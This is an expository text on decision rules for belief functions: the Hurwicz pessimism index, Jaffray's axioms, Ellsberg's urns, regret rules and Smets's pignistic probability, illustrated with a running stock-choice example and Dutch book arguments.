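Stock f₁ is ahead by 6.7 at the lower end and behind by 13.7 at the upper end. It therefore ranks higher when 6.7α is greater than 13.7(1 − α), or when α is above 13.7 ÷ 20.4, which is about 0.67. The investor only needs to judge whether her α is above or below 0.67.

The utilities, not the index α, account for dislike of risk. Someone who dislikes risk may turn down an even bet on a fair coin, but α does not affect how they value it because the bet's lower and upper values are the same.

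The Hurwicz rule never overturns a ranking that holds under every compatible probability, since the better option's interval is then higher at both ends. But the rule can choose an option that isn't the best under any compatible probability. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.4 and bets on A and not-A, each bet scores 1 − α, so a person with α above 0.6 takes the sure 0.4. If she can toss a coin to choose between the bets, she should add that plan to her list before scoring the options. It is worth 0.5.

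### Strat's reading of α as a chance

In *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, the conference version of his 1990 article, Strat (2013) interprets the index as a probability. His example is a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four sectors show $1, two show $5, two show $10 and one shows $20. The tenth is covered, but it must show one of the same four amounts. The nine visible sectors contribute $5.40 to the expected value of a spin. The covered one adds between $0.10 and $2, so the expected value is between $5.50 and $7.40. This interval alone doesn't settle whether to pay $6 for a spin.

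Strat imagines that either the carnival operator or a friend of the player chose the covered amount. The operator would have chosen $1 and the friend $20. If α is the probability that the operator chose it, a spin is worth $7.40 − $1.90α, and paying $6 is worthwhile if α is below about 0.74. Since the operator may well have covered the sector on purpose, Strat suggests setting α to 1 and paying no more than $5.50.

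α is the chance that the ambiguity will resolve as unfavourably as possible for the decision-maker, and 1 − α is the chance that it will resolve as favourably as possible. Strat proves that the expected value under this assumption equals the Hurwicz score. He also allows a separate α for each focal set, which would suit a wheel with one sector covered by the operator and another by a friend.

This reading works well for the wheel, where the alternative is to keep a sure $6. It works less well for two stocks, because the scenario that is bad for one may not be bad for the other. Suppose α is 0.5. When the investor scores f₁, the mass of 0.3 on the whole frame goes half to scenario 1, where f₁ does best, and half to scenario 3, where it does worst. When she scores f₄, it goes half to scenario 2 and half to scenario 1. The two scores therefore come from different probability distributions:

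| Distribution used to score | Probabilities of scenarios 1, 2, 3 | Value of f₁ | Value of f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | 32.3 | 28.2 |
| f₄ | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 32.6 | 35.8 |

The rule compares the 32.3 in the first row with the 35.8 in the second and picks f₄. An investor who used the first distribution for both stocks would buy f₁. The operator of a wheel might respond to what a player does, but the state of the economy doesn't depend on which stock she buys. Strat acknowledges that the method assumes the same chance for both choices, and that whether this is realistic depends on the situation. For the stocks, α is easier to defend as a measure of the investor's attitude, meaning how much she wants to guard against the worst.

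### Why only the worst and best outcomes count

Jaffray's axioms lead to a similar rule without a story about who controls the outcome. His *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989) extends the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to options described by masses on sets of outcomes. A ranking of such options satisfies the same three axioms exactly when every set A of outcomes has a utility U(A) and options rank by

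U = the sum of m(A) × U(A) over all focal sets A.

This reduces to expected utility when the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution. Otherwise, the person has to supply a utility for every set of outcomes, and even four outcomes have 11 sets with more than one member.

Jaffray reduced this burden with a further axiom, *dominance*. It applies when a person compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, knowing only that she will receive some outcome from the set she chooses. If the worst outcome in A is at least as good as the worst in B, and the best in A is at least as good as the best in B, then A ranks at least as high as B. Two sets with the same worst and best outcomes therefore rank equally, whatever other outcomes lie between them.

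This is hard to believe at first. Imagine receiving one prize from {0, 1, 1000} or one from {0, 999, 1000}, with no further information. Most people would prefer the second set. But each set could arise from many different tickets, and here are two ways in which it could happen:

| State | First pair: ticket on {0, 1, 1000} | First pair: ticket on {0, 999, 1000} | Second pair: ticket on {0, 1, 1000} | Second pair: ticket on {0, 999, 1000} |
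|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 1000 | 999 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 3 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pair, the ticket on {0, 1, 1000} pays at least as much in every state and more in two of them. In the second pair, the ticket on {0, 999, 1000} does. A person who always prefers {0, 999, 1000} will therefore choose the worse ticket in the first pair, and a person who always prefers {0, 1, 1000} will do so in the second. Someone who values the tickets only by their sets of prizes must rank the two sets as equal to avoid both mistakes.

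The argument rules out several rivals to the Hurwicz rule. Ronald Yager proposed weighting all the payoffs in a focal set by rank. With one set of weights that Denœux calculates for a cautious person (about 0.08 for the best payoff, 0.24 for the middle one and 0.68 for the worst), the two sets of prizes are worth about 82 and 318, so that person would prefer {0, 999, 1000} in both pairs. Sharing each mass equally among the members of its set also makes the set's value depend on the middle prize.

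The argument does not apply to a Bayesian who gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4, because she does not value a ticket by its set of prizes alone. She correctly prefers the ticket on {0, 1, 1000} in the first pair and the other ticket in the second.

Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, call the assumption she rejects the *neutrality axiom*. Under it, two options are equally good whenever they put the same masses on the same sets of outcomes. Their example is a television retailer who must decide at closing time whether to serve one more customer and miss a concert. Of his customers, 60% own a cheap set, 30% a medium-priced one and 10% an expensive one. People replace a set with one in the same price range or the next one up, so the masses are 0.6 on {cheap, medium}, 0.3 on {medium, expensive} and 0.1 on {expensive}.

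Both approaches use the 60%, 30% and 10%, but they differ in how they treat the rate at which customers move up a price range. A Bayesian retailer must estimate this rate, whereas Jaffray and Wakker assume he knows nothing about it. Suppose the three kinds of sale are worth 10, 20 and 40 to him and the concert is worth 20. Serving the customer is then worth between 16 and 28, and under the Hurwicz rule he serves her if α is below 2/3. The neutrality axiom is reasonable if he has no idea how often people move up. If he suspects that few do, the mass function omits something he knows, and he should not use an attitude to ambiguity as a substitute for it.

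Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz had already used different axioms to show that a choice under complete ignorance should depend only on the worst and best outcomes. One of their axioms requires the choice to stay the same when a duplicate state, such as life on Mars in the stock example, is deleted. Denœux considers their result a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule.

Jaffray's axioms allow α to depend on the worst and best possible outcomes. For each such pair, he defines a *local pessimism index*, the α at which a person is indifferent between two options. The first gives some outcome in the range from the worst to the best, and the person knows nothing more about it. The second gives the worst outcome with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Someone might have an index of 0.5 when the outcomes are 0 and 10, and 0.9 when they are 0 and 1,000,000. The Hurwicz rule adds the assumption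 that the index is the same for every pair.

### When the index is itself an interval

A person may find it as hard to name an exact α as to name an exact probability. Denœux and Shenoy's axioms do not require completeness, so each pair of worst and best outcomes can have a range of indices instead of one. Their axioms also use Dempster's rule, while Jaffray's axioms average the masses of two options. Someone who interprets belief as strength of support can therefore use the approach, whereas Jaffray justified his axioms by interpreting belief functions as bounds on probabilities.

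To find the range, we offer the person a ticket that pays either 0 or 100, about which she knows nothing else, and compare it with a lottery that pays 100 with a known chance. We start with a chance of 0, when she prefers the ticket, and raise it until she can no longer rank the two, say at 0.2. We then start from a chance of 1, when she prefers the lottery, and lower it until she can no longer rank them, say at 0.5. The ticket's utility is then an interval from 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where 100 counts as 1, and her index ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

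If she uses this range for every pair of outcomes, each stock's interval runs from its score at α = 0.8 to its score at α = 0.5. The interval is [30.3, 32.3] for f₁ and [27.7, 35.8] for f₄. Neither interval is higher at both ends, so the stocks remain incomparable. An investor whose index ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 gets [29.7, 31.0] for f₁ and [25.0, 30.4] for f₄, so she buys f₁. The stocks are incomparable only if the break-even value of 0.67 lies inside an investor's range.

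A range from 0 to 1 gives interval bound dominance, and a range of a single number gives the Hurwicz rule. In the general theory, someone facing prizes of 0, 10, 50 and 100 has to supply 24 numbers. The dominance axiom reduces these to 14, and a constant range reduces them to four, the utilities of the two middle prizes and the two ends of the range. The theory lets the investor say how far her attitude settles the choice, but if she has to buy a stock today and her range includes 0.67, she still needs another basis for choosing.

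### What people choose from urns

The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones comes from a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Many choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No single probability distribution explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite, since yellow wins either bet in the second pair.

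With masses of 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow} and a prize of 100, the bets have these values:

| Bet | Interval | Score | Score if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | [33.3, 33.3] | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | [0, 66.7] | 66.7 × (1 − α) | 26.7 |
| Red or yellow | [33.3, 100] | 100 − 66.7 × α | 60.0 |
| Black or yellow | [66.7, 66.7] | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Both common choices follow from any α above 0.5. Giang and Shenoy get the same pattern in *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) by assuming that a person values a ticket she knows nothing about at 0.4 of the prize, which corresponds to α = 0.6. Their theory rests on different axioms and covers only belief functions whose focal sets fall into separate groups and are nested within each group. The urn's belief function meets this condition, but the one for the four stocks does not, because {1} and {3} both lie inside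 the whole frame and neither contains the other.

Ellsberg's pattern violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires that a payoff two options share in some state not affect the choice between them. Here the options share the payoff on yellow, which changes from 0 in one choice to 100 in the other. Jaffray and Wakker keep the principle only for unambiguous propositions. Yellow is ambiguous because it shares a focal set with black, so the pattern is consistent with the weaker principle. If the shared payoff were on red, the principle would apply and the Hurwicz rule would satisfy it. Jaffray and Wakker cite earlier experiments by Michèle Cohen and Jaffray which suggest that people follow this weaker version.

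*On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that the pattern is clearly irrational in some settings, but that the sure-thing principle tacitly assumes that one person acts on both preferences for the same draw. On a single draw, the two favoured bets together pay exactly 100 whatever the colour, and so do the two rejected bets. Yet a person with α = 0.6 who scores the bets one at a time values the favoured pair at 100 and the rejected pair at 86.7, so she would pay up to 13.3 to exchange the rejected pair for the favoured one, even though both pay the same. She avoids this by adding up the payoffs before applying the rule. If the bets depend on separate draws, *On rereading Savage* finds it less obvious that the pattern violates the principle.

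Ellsberg also described two urns, each with 100 black and white balls. One has 50 of each color, and the other has unknown proportions. A bet on black is worth 50 with the first urn and 100 × (1 − α) with the second, so a person with α above 0.5 prefers the known urn. According to a review cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017), a median of 59% of subjects across studies were averse to ambiguity, which leaves roughly four in ten who were indifferent or preferred the unknown urn.

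Denœux and Shenoy discuss an urn example that suggests much more pessimism. The urn holds a known number of balls, of which exactly one is red and the others have unknown colours. The player names a colour and wins if a ball of that colour is drawn. Everyone chose red with up to seven balls, but some people chose another colour with eight or more. With n balls, red has a chance of 1/n and any other colour has an interval from 0 to (n − 1)/n, so the Hurwicz rule favours red when α is above (n − 2)/(n − 1). Choosing red with seven balls therefore requires an α of at least 5/6 (about 0.83), and choosing another colour with eight requires an α of at most 6/7 (about 0.86).

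If everyone had an index above 0.8, nearly everyone would avoid the unknown urn in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, but many people don't. The experiments had different participants, so this doesn't prove that an individual's index changes from one bet to the next. The number of colours may also explain some of the gap. A person who imagines the other balls spread over several colours has another reason to choose red, and the Hurwicz rule doesn't account for the number of colours.

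In another example, each of two urns holds 1,000 numbered balls. The first has one ball for each number from 1 to 1,000, and the second has an unknown mix of numbers. The player wins 100 if the ball drawn has one particular number. Many people prefer the second urn, but at such long odds this preference is not evidence of optimism. Under the rule, the first urn is worth 0.1 and the second is worth 100 × (1 − α), so the second is worth more for any α below 0.999. Even someone with an α of 0.85, who would avoid the ambiguous bets in both of Ellsberg's experiments, values it at 15.

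These experiments show that the Hurwicz rule can describe choices that expected utility cannot, but they don't show that people ought to have an α above 0.5, or any particular α.

### Choosing by regret

Another way to complete the ranking is to compare each option's payoff with the other options' payoffs. The *regret* of an option in a scenario is the best payoff available in that scenario minus the option's payoff. An older rule chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest, and Yager extended it to belief functions. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret in each focal set and averages these regrets, weighting each by the mass of its focal set. She then chooses the option with the smallest average, called the *expected maximal regret*.

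With only f₁ and f₄ on offer, f₁ has regrets of 0, 51 and 2 in the three scenarios, and f₄ has regrets of 15, 0 and 0. So

Regret of f₁ = 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 51 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 51 = 25.7

Regret of f₄ = 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 15 = 13.5

The investor buys f₄ without having to name a pessimism index. When every focal set has one member, the rule gives the same ranking as expected utility.

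But the result depends on what else is for sale. Suppose a broker adds a stock f₆ that pays 70 in scenario 1 and nothing in the other two:

| Stock | Regrets with f₆ on offer | Expected maximal regret | Without f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 33, 51, 2 | 38.9 | 25.7 |
| f₄ | 48, 0, 0 | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| f₆ | 0, 76, 25 | 40.5 | – |

The investor now buys f₁. Adding f₆ has reversed her ranking of f₁ and f₄, even though she doesn't want f₆ and its availability gives her no information about the economy. Both f₁ and f₄ have 33 more regret in scenario 1. This adds 33 to f₄'s largest regret in three of the four focal sets, but f₁'s largest regret in {1, 2} and in the whole frame is still the 51 from scenario 2.

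Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms exclude such reversals. Someone who will suffer from knowing what she missed could defend the reversal because f₆ gives her something new to miss, but that disappointment should then be included in the utilities. For an investor who cares only about the payoffs, the reversal is a serious defect, since a broker could change which stock she buys by listing others that she will never buy. The Hurwicz rule avoids this problem because it scores each option by its own payoffs.

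### What could justify a particular α

Sometimes the facts suggest a value for α. If an opponent controls what the evidence leaves open, as in many games, α should be 1. An investor has no such opponent. She could infer her α from her choices in simpler cases, such as the ticket that pays 0 or 100, and apply it to the stocks. This would make her choices consistent, but it wouldn't justify her attitude to ambiguity.

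Schubert (1995), in *On ρ in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, thinks it unwarranted to assume a single value without evidence about it. He proposes treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable. For someone who wants only to maximise her own expected utility, this is the same as setting α to 0.5, so she buys f₄.

When several people compete to have the highest expected utility, Schubert instead ranks an option by the length of the range of α over which it scores highest. His example has four options with values [0.5, 0.6], [0.4, 0.7], [0.3, 0.9] and [0.2, 1]. The last two both score 0.6 at α = 0.5, but the third scores highest over only 0.1 of the range and the fourth over 0.5, so a competitor picks the fourth. Between the two stocks, f₄ scores higher over about 0.67 of the range.

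Assuming a uniform distribution over α applies the principle of indifference to the index instead of the economy, and it has the same weakness. Jaffray and Wakker mention the standard complaint that someone who knows nothing about a number also knows nothing about its square. If the square of 1 − α is uniform, α averages 1/3. If the square root of 1 − α is uniform, α averages 2/3, and f₄'s lead over f₁ shrinks to 0.1.

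Ma and colleagues calculate α from the mass function, so that caution increases with the amount of ambiguity. For Ellsberg's bet on black, this gives an α of 2/3 and a value of about 22, which is below the 33 for red and so matches most people's preference for red. Denœux, who reviews this work, finds little other justification for the formula. It is also hard to see why two people with the same evidence must be equally cautious, as the formula implies.

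Strat acknowledges that the evidence justifies neither a choice of α nor a choice of prior. If the covered sector on the wheel might also show $2, giving each amount an equal chance lowers the sector's average from $9.00 to $7.60, but its Hurwicz score does not change. If the added possibility is $50 instead, the average rises, and so does the Hurwicz score for any α below 1. Strat sees only weak reasons to prefer his method, one being that it requires only one additional number. In his 1990 article, he also stresses that the method keeps the evidence separate from the assumption, so a reader who disagrees with the α can replace it without rebuilding the masses.

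Strat adds that for any Bayesian valuation there is some α that gives the same number. This holds for each option separately, but two options may need different values of α. A Bayesian who assigns the scenarios probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1 would value f₁ at 35.6, the top of its interval, which requires α = 0, and f₄ at 22.3, the bottom of its interval, which requires α = 1. Choosing α therefore differs from choosing a prior. A fixed α can give two options values that no single set of scenario probabilities supports, and it can also lead to conflicting choices over time.

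Another advantage of a prior is that it is a claim about the world. If the investor gives scenario 2 a probability of 0.1, a colleague can offer reasons why it should be 0.3, and later events may support one figure over the other. No economic event could show that an α of 0.6 was wrong. If she has even a rough basis for judging how likely scenario 2 is, she should use it before turning to α.

When she has no such basis, she has better reason to use the index. She can set it once, without considering these stocks or which one she wants to own, and reuse it in other problems. A prior for these three scenarios would be a new guess that she couldn't use elsewhere. She should also report the break-even value of 0.67 with her choice. If the simpler bets put her index between 0.5 and 0.6, its exact value doesn't affect the choice, and she can buy f₄.

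## Choosing by turning the interval into one probability

An investor who does not want to pick a pessimism index can turn her masses into a single probability distribution and maximise expected utility, as a Bayesian does. In his foreword to Shafer's 1976 book, which Denœux and Shenoy quote, Dempster wrote that because decisions have to be made, a statistician must be ready to "upgrade his vaguer forms of belief into precisely additive probabilities". Philippe Smets, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, proposed the best-known method for turning masses into probabilities.

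### Two levels of belief

Smets's *transferable belief model* separates holding a belief from acting on it. In *The Transferable Belief Model*, Smets and Kennes (1994) call the first the *credal* level, from the Latin for "I believe", and the second the *pignistic* level, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet.

At the credal level, a person's beliefs are represented only by masses, and new evidence transfers mass from one set of possibilities to another. In the detective example, the alibis of two lodgers transferred the mass of 0.95 to the other three. The transferable belief model is named after these transfers.

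At the pignistic level, the person converts her masses into probabilities, but only when she has to bet. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, insists that these probabilities are not her beliefs. Suppose a witness with a reliability of 0.7 says that a murderer was a man. A Bayesian who began with even odds on the murderer's sex would give "a man did it" a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets would also use 0.85 if he had to bet, but he accepts only the 0.7 as belief. The other 0.15 would make sense as belief only if someone had picked the murderer at random from a population that was half male.

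He gets this figure by sharing each mass equally among the members of its focal set. The result is the *pignistic probability*:

BetP(x) = the sum of m(A) ÷ |A| over all focal sets A that contain x

Here |A| is the number of possibilities in A. For the three economic scenarios,

BetP(1) = 0.4 + 0.2/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.6

BetP(2) = 0.2/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.2

BetP(3) = 0.1 + 0.3/3 = 0.2

With these probabilities, f₁ is worth 31.8 and f₄ is worth 33.4, so the investor buys f₄. If all four stocks are for sale, she buys f₂, which is worth 43.8.

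Equal sharing is one way of dividing the masses, so the pignistic probability is always compatible with the evidence. Ranking options by their expected utility under it therefore never reverses a ranking that holds under every compatible probability, and the option with the highest expected utility under it is always E-admissible. The Hurwicz rule never reverses such a ranking either, but it can select an option that is not E-admissible.

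However, Denœux and Shenoy object that nothing in Smets's theory represents a person's attitude to ambiguity. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the conversion gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so a bet on red is as good as a bet on black. Someone who strictly prefers red cannot be following Smets's rule.

### Why equal shares

Many distributions are compatible with the same masses, and Smets needs a reason to single out this one. His main argument uses an example about buying a drink. Two friends, G and J, will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit tonight. Their host can buy only one drink (coke, wine or beer) and wants to buy the one his visitor would like.

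Suppose he knows that G will want wine or beer, and knows nothing about J's tastes. He could convert his beliefs about each friend separately and then average the results. Equal sharing gives wine and beer 1/2 each for G, and each drink 1/3 for J, so the averages are 1/6 for coke and 5/12 each for wine and beer. Or he could average the masses first, which puts 0.5 on {wine, beer} and 0.5 on the set of all three drinks, and then convert. Equal sharing gives the same probabilities this way.

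Smets requires the two routes to agree for any beliefs and any known odds. This is the *linearity* axiom, and with two modest additions it leaves only one possible conversion:

1. Any mass function is a weighted average of simpler ones, each of which puts all its mass on a single set. By linearity, a person who knows how to convert the simple ones can convert them all.
2. If all the mass is on a set A, everything outside A is impossible and gets a probability of 0.
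3. Relabelling the members of A does not change the evidence, so they must have equal probabilities, which makes each of them 1/|A|.

*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (2013), which Smets first presented at a conference in 1989, extends the derivation beyond Shafer's belief functions to other measures of belief. It also shows that starting from beliefs or from plausibilities gives the same probabilities. Smets (2005) later argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept linearity, which he called "not ad hoc but unavoidable".

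Linearity is a reasonable requirement for the host, who knows the odds of the coin, but it doesn't imply that he needs a probability distribution. The Hurwicz score is also linear, since a drink's score under the averaged masses is the average of its scores for G and J. Smets therefore needs a separate argument for using a single distribution.

### Forced bets and sure losses

He takes that argument from the Bayesians. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Suppose someone's interval for A is [0.4, 0.7], and she has to price two tickets, one that pays 100 if A is true and one that pays 100 if A is false. An opponent then chooses whether she buys or sells each ticket at her price. If she names her beliefs, 40 and 30, the opponent buys both tickets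 for 70 and collects 100. If she names her plausibilities, 70 and 60, the opponent sells her both for 130 and pays out 100. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 100.

The pignistic prices, 55 and 45, are safe, but so are 45 and 55. The argument therefore supports using some probability distribution, but linearity determines which one. The argument also assumes that the investor cannot decline to trade. She has to buy one of two stocks, but she doesn't have to quote prices at which she would take either side of every bet.

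Snow (1998), in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books*, objected that Smets's model is still open to sure losses. One of Smets's examples shows how a loss can arise when beliefs change. A circuit has failed, and a sensor will show whether it is pink. Circuits from factory A are green, and those from factory B are white or pink. Smets holds that a reading of "not pink" gives no reason to change one's belief about which factory made the broken circuit.

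Suppose an engineer has a mass of 0.3 on factory A and 0.7 on factory B. Her pignistic probabilities are 0.3 for green and 0.35 each for white and pink. At these probabilities, she will pay 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if the circuit is green, and 10.50 for one that pays 30 if it is pink. An opponent sells her both tickets for a total of 40.50.

- If the sensor shows pink, she collects 30 and has lost 10.50.
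- If it shows "not pink", the 0.7 moves to white and green stays at 0.3. She sells the first ticket back for 30 and has again lost 10.50.

If a Bayesian with the same starting probabilities learned that the circuit is not pink, she would raise her probability of green to 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46, so she would refuse to sell her ticket for 30.

Smets replies that the Bayesian's calculation suits a circuit drawn at random, but here nobody drew one. That may justify keeping the belief in factory A at 0.3, but the engineer's losses are the same however the circuit came to fail. One could also defend Smets by saying that the betting prices someone accepts today don't commit her to particular prices tomorrow. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* grants that merely picking a new distribution after learning something doesn't expose a person to a Dutch book. She is exposed if she announces in advance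 a rule for responding to each thing she might learn, and the rule isn't ordinary conditional probability. Smets's theory is such a rule, because it fixes both how the masses move and how to convert them into probabilities.

The engineer can protect herself by refusing one of the trades. But Smets assumed that she could not refuse bets when he argued for a single distribution, so he cannot dismiss forced bets just because the trades happen at different times.

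### What happens when a scenario is split

Equal sharing also brings back the problem that the principle of indifference had with life near Sirius. Suppose the investor again splits scenario 1 according to whether there is life on Mars. The mass of 0.4 now belongs to a set of two states, the 0.2 to a set of three, and the 0.3 to a set of four. Two of the three states that share the 0.2 belong to scenario 1, and so do two of the four that share the 0.3. So

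BetP(1) = 0.4 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.683

and scenarios 2 and 3 get 0.142 and 0.175. Stock f₁ is now worth 32.85 and f₄ only 30.18, so she buys f₁. The belief intervals for the three scenarios have not changed, nor have the lower and upper expected utilities of the stocks.

Finer splits push the values further apart:

| States in scenario 1 | Probabilities of scenarios 1, 2, 3 | f₁ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
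| 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| 2 | 0.68, 0.14, 0.18 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 0.83, 0.04, 0.13 | 34.7 | 24.7 |
| ever more | towards 0.9, 0, 0.1 | towards 35.6 | towards 22.3 |

The last row contains the upper expected utility of f₁ and the lower expected utility of f₄. Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, proved the general result that an option's pignistic value ranges between its lower and upper expected utilities over all the ways of splitting the states. For instance, splitting scenario 3 much more finely than scenario 2, and scenario 2 much more finely than scenario 1, moves the pignistic value of f₁ towards its lower expected utility of 29.0, because nearly all of each mass then goes to the scenario in its focal set where f₁ does worst.

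Wilson thinks the choice of frame is largely arbitrary in many problems, and therefore finds it natural to look at all the splits together. An investor who does this gets the same overlapping intervals she started with.

Smets knew the result but interpreted it differently. Collecting the pignistic probabilities for every possible frame gives the whole set of compatible probabilities. He thought this explained where the set comes from without assuming that it contains a hidden true probability. To make a decision, however, a person must first fix a *betting frame*, the list of possibilities on which she can place separate stakes. Two states count as one if the stakes on them must always be equal.

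This solves the problem of life on Mars as long as f₁ and f₄ are the only stocks on offer. Neither stock's payoff depends on whether there is life there, so the two halves of scenario 1 merge and the investor prefers f₄. If a broker adds a poor stock whose payoff does depend on it, she must keep the two halves separate, and she then prefers f₁ to f₄ although she has learned nothing about either. The regret rule had the same defect. Denœux calls the choice of betting frame a critical design issue that people often overlook, and adds that it is not always clear how to choose one.

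Smets defends the dependence on the frame with the example of a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C₁ or C₂, and the second that circuit D is in state D₁, D₂ or D₃. The guard is completely ignorant about both, so his pignistic probabilities are 1/2 for C₁ and 1/3 for D₁. He then reads that C is in state C₁ exactly when D is in state D₁. A Bayesian who had started with 1/2 and 1/3 would have to revise one of the numbers without knowing which. Smets's guard need not revise anything, since his belief in each proposition is 0 and only the betting frames differ.

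That is a fair point about belief, but it works as a guide to betting only if the guard keeps to one frame at a time. If he bet using both, he would pay 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if C₁ is true and sell for 33.3 a ticket that pays 100 if D₁ is true. The payoffs would cancel, and he would be 16.7 poorer.

The right frame can also depend on where the masses came from. When they summarise partial knowledge of real chances, as with the urn, *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) rejects applying the formula directly to the outcomes as "an erroneous strategy". The correct conversion then amounts to treating every distribution in the known set as equally likely and averaging them. If the investor's masses were of this kind, f₁ would be worth about 31.6 and f₄ about 32.7.

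### Two other conversions

The *plausibility transformation* gives each state a probability proportional to its plausibility. The plausibilities of the three scenarios are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22.

The intersection probability, described in *The intersection probability* (2022), gives each scenario its belief plus a fraction of the gap between its belief and its plausibility, using the same fraction for every scenario. The beliefs in the single scenarios are 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. The widths of the three intervals add up to 1.3, so each scenario gets its belief plus 0.5/1.3, or about 38%, of the width of its interval. This gives probabilities of 0.59, 0.19 and 0.22.

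| Conversion | f₁ | f₄ | f₁ after the Mars split | f₄ after the Mars split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 31.80 | 33.40 | 32.85 | 30.18 |
| Plausibility | 30.56 | 37.67 | 32.70 | 32.44 |
| Intersection | 31.68 | 33.03 | 32.07 | 31.96 |

All three conversions lead to choosing f₄ on the original frame and f₁ after the split, so changing the formula does not stop the choice from depending on the frame.

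The plausibility transformation has one advantage over equal sharing, which is that it fits Dempster's rule. Denœux explains that combining two belief functions and then converting the result gives the same probabilities as converting each one first and then combining them. If the engineer with the broken circuit used this transformation, she could not lose money to the scheme above. Her probabilities would start at 0.18 for green and 0.41 each for white and pink, and learning "not pink" would raise green to 0.3 by the ordinary Bayesian calculation.

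But her evidence gives green an interval of exactly [0.3, 0.3], and she would initially value a ticket on green at 18 instead of 30. The plausibility transformation can therefore contradict the evidence and reverse a ranking that holds under every probability compatible with it. It also fails the host's test, because averaging first would give coke 1/5 instead of 1/6. Denœux knows of no argument for using it to make decisions, as opposed to approximating a belief function.

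The intersection probability keeps each single state inside its interval, but not always each set of states. Suppose a pair of states has a mass of 0.5 and a set of four other states has the remaining 0.5. The intersection probability gives each of the six states 1/6, so the pair gets 1/3, although its belief and plausibility are both 1/2. Of the three conversions, only the pignistic one always keeps every set inside its interval, which is a good reason to prefer it for a single choice on a frame that nobody disputes.

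### When new evidence arrives

A Bayesian who began with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would make the same choice between f₁ and f₄ as Smets's investor. Their choices can differ after they learn something, because the Bayesian updates her probabilities while Smets's investor goes back and updates her masses.

Suppose both learn that scenario 3 will not happen. The Bayesian deletes its 0.2 and rescales the rest, which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for scenarios 1 and 2. Smets's investor discards the 0.1 assigned to scenario 3 alone and moves the 0.3 on the whole frame to {1, 2}. She now divides that 0.3 between two scenarios instead of three, and after rescaling she has 0.72 and 0.28. Stock f₄ is worth 35.5 to the Bayesian and 37.0 to Smets's investor, so only the Bayesian would sell it for a sure 36.

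If they had learned instead that scenario 2 would not happen, both would have arrived at 0.75 for scenario 1 and 0.25 for scenario 3. The difference comes from which scenarios in each focal set the news rules out, so it is hard to predict without doing the calculation.

A yes-or-no question allows a cleaner comparison. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) simulates many ways two sources can bear on a claim and tests which formula recovers the true probability in each. In one case, the first source supports the claim with a mass of 0.8 and the second opposes it with a mass of 0.3. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.74 and a plausibility of 0.92. The pignistic probability is their midpoint, 0.83, and the claim was true in 82.9% of the simulated rounds.

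They also used each formula to bet repeatedly at even odds, over varying masses. Betting with the pignistic probability increased wealth by an average of 0.227 bits a round, where one bit means a doubling. Using the belief as the probability gave 0.171 bits, and using the plausibility gave 0.121. After 100 rounds at these rates, a bettor who used the belief would have about a fiftieth as much money as one who used the pignistic probability.

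The pignistic probability does so well because it divides the undecided cases equally between true and false, which exactly matches how the simulation settles them. Each source either has decisive evidence or gives no information, and the two sources can't both be decisive. When neither is, a fair coin determines whether the claim is true. The correct probability would be the belief of 0.74 if the undecided cases always turned out false, and the plausibility of 0.92 if they always turned out true.

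A Bayesian can reach the same 0.83 without masses. She starts at even odds and assumes that a source without decisive evidence guesses at random. The first source alone would then raise her probability to 0.9, and the second alone would lower it to 0.35. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 0.35/0.65, or about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83. The two methods always agree when two such sources conflict.

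The pignistic probability differs from the Bayesian's probability when both sources support the claim. If their masses are 0.8 and 0.3, the combined belief is 0.86 and the pignistic probability is 0.93. The Bayesian gets 0.94 because two guessers would often contradict each other, so she takes the agreement as a sign that the sources are reliable. Dempster's rule doesn't revise their reliability when they agree. If both masses are 0.3, the gap is wider. The pignistic probability is 0.755 and the Bayesian's is 0.775, so someone who acts only above 0.76 would act on the Bayesian's figure but not on the pignistic one.

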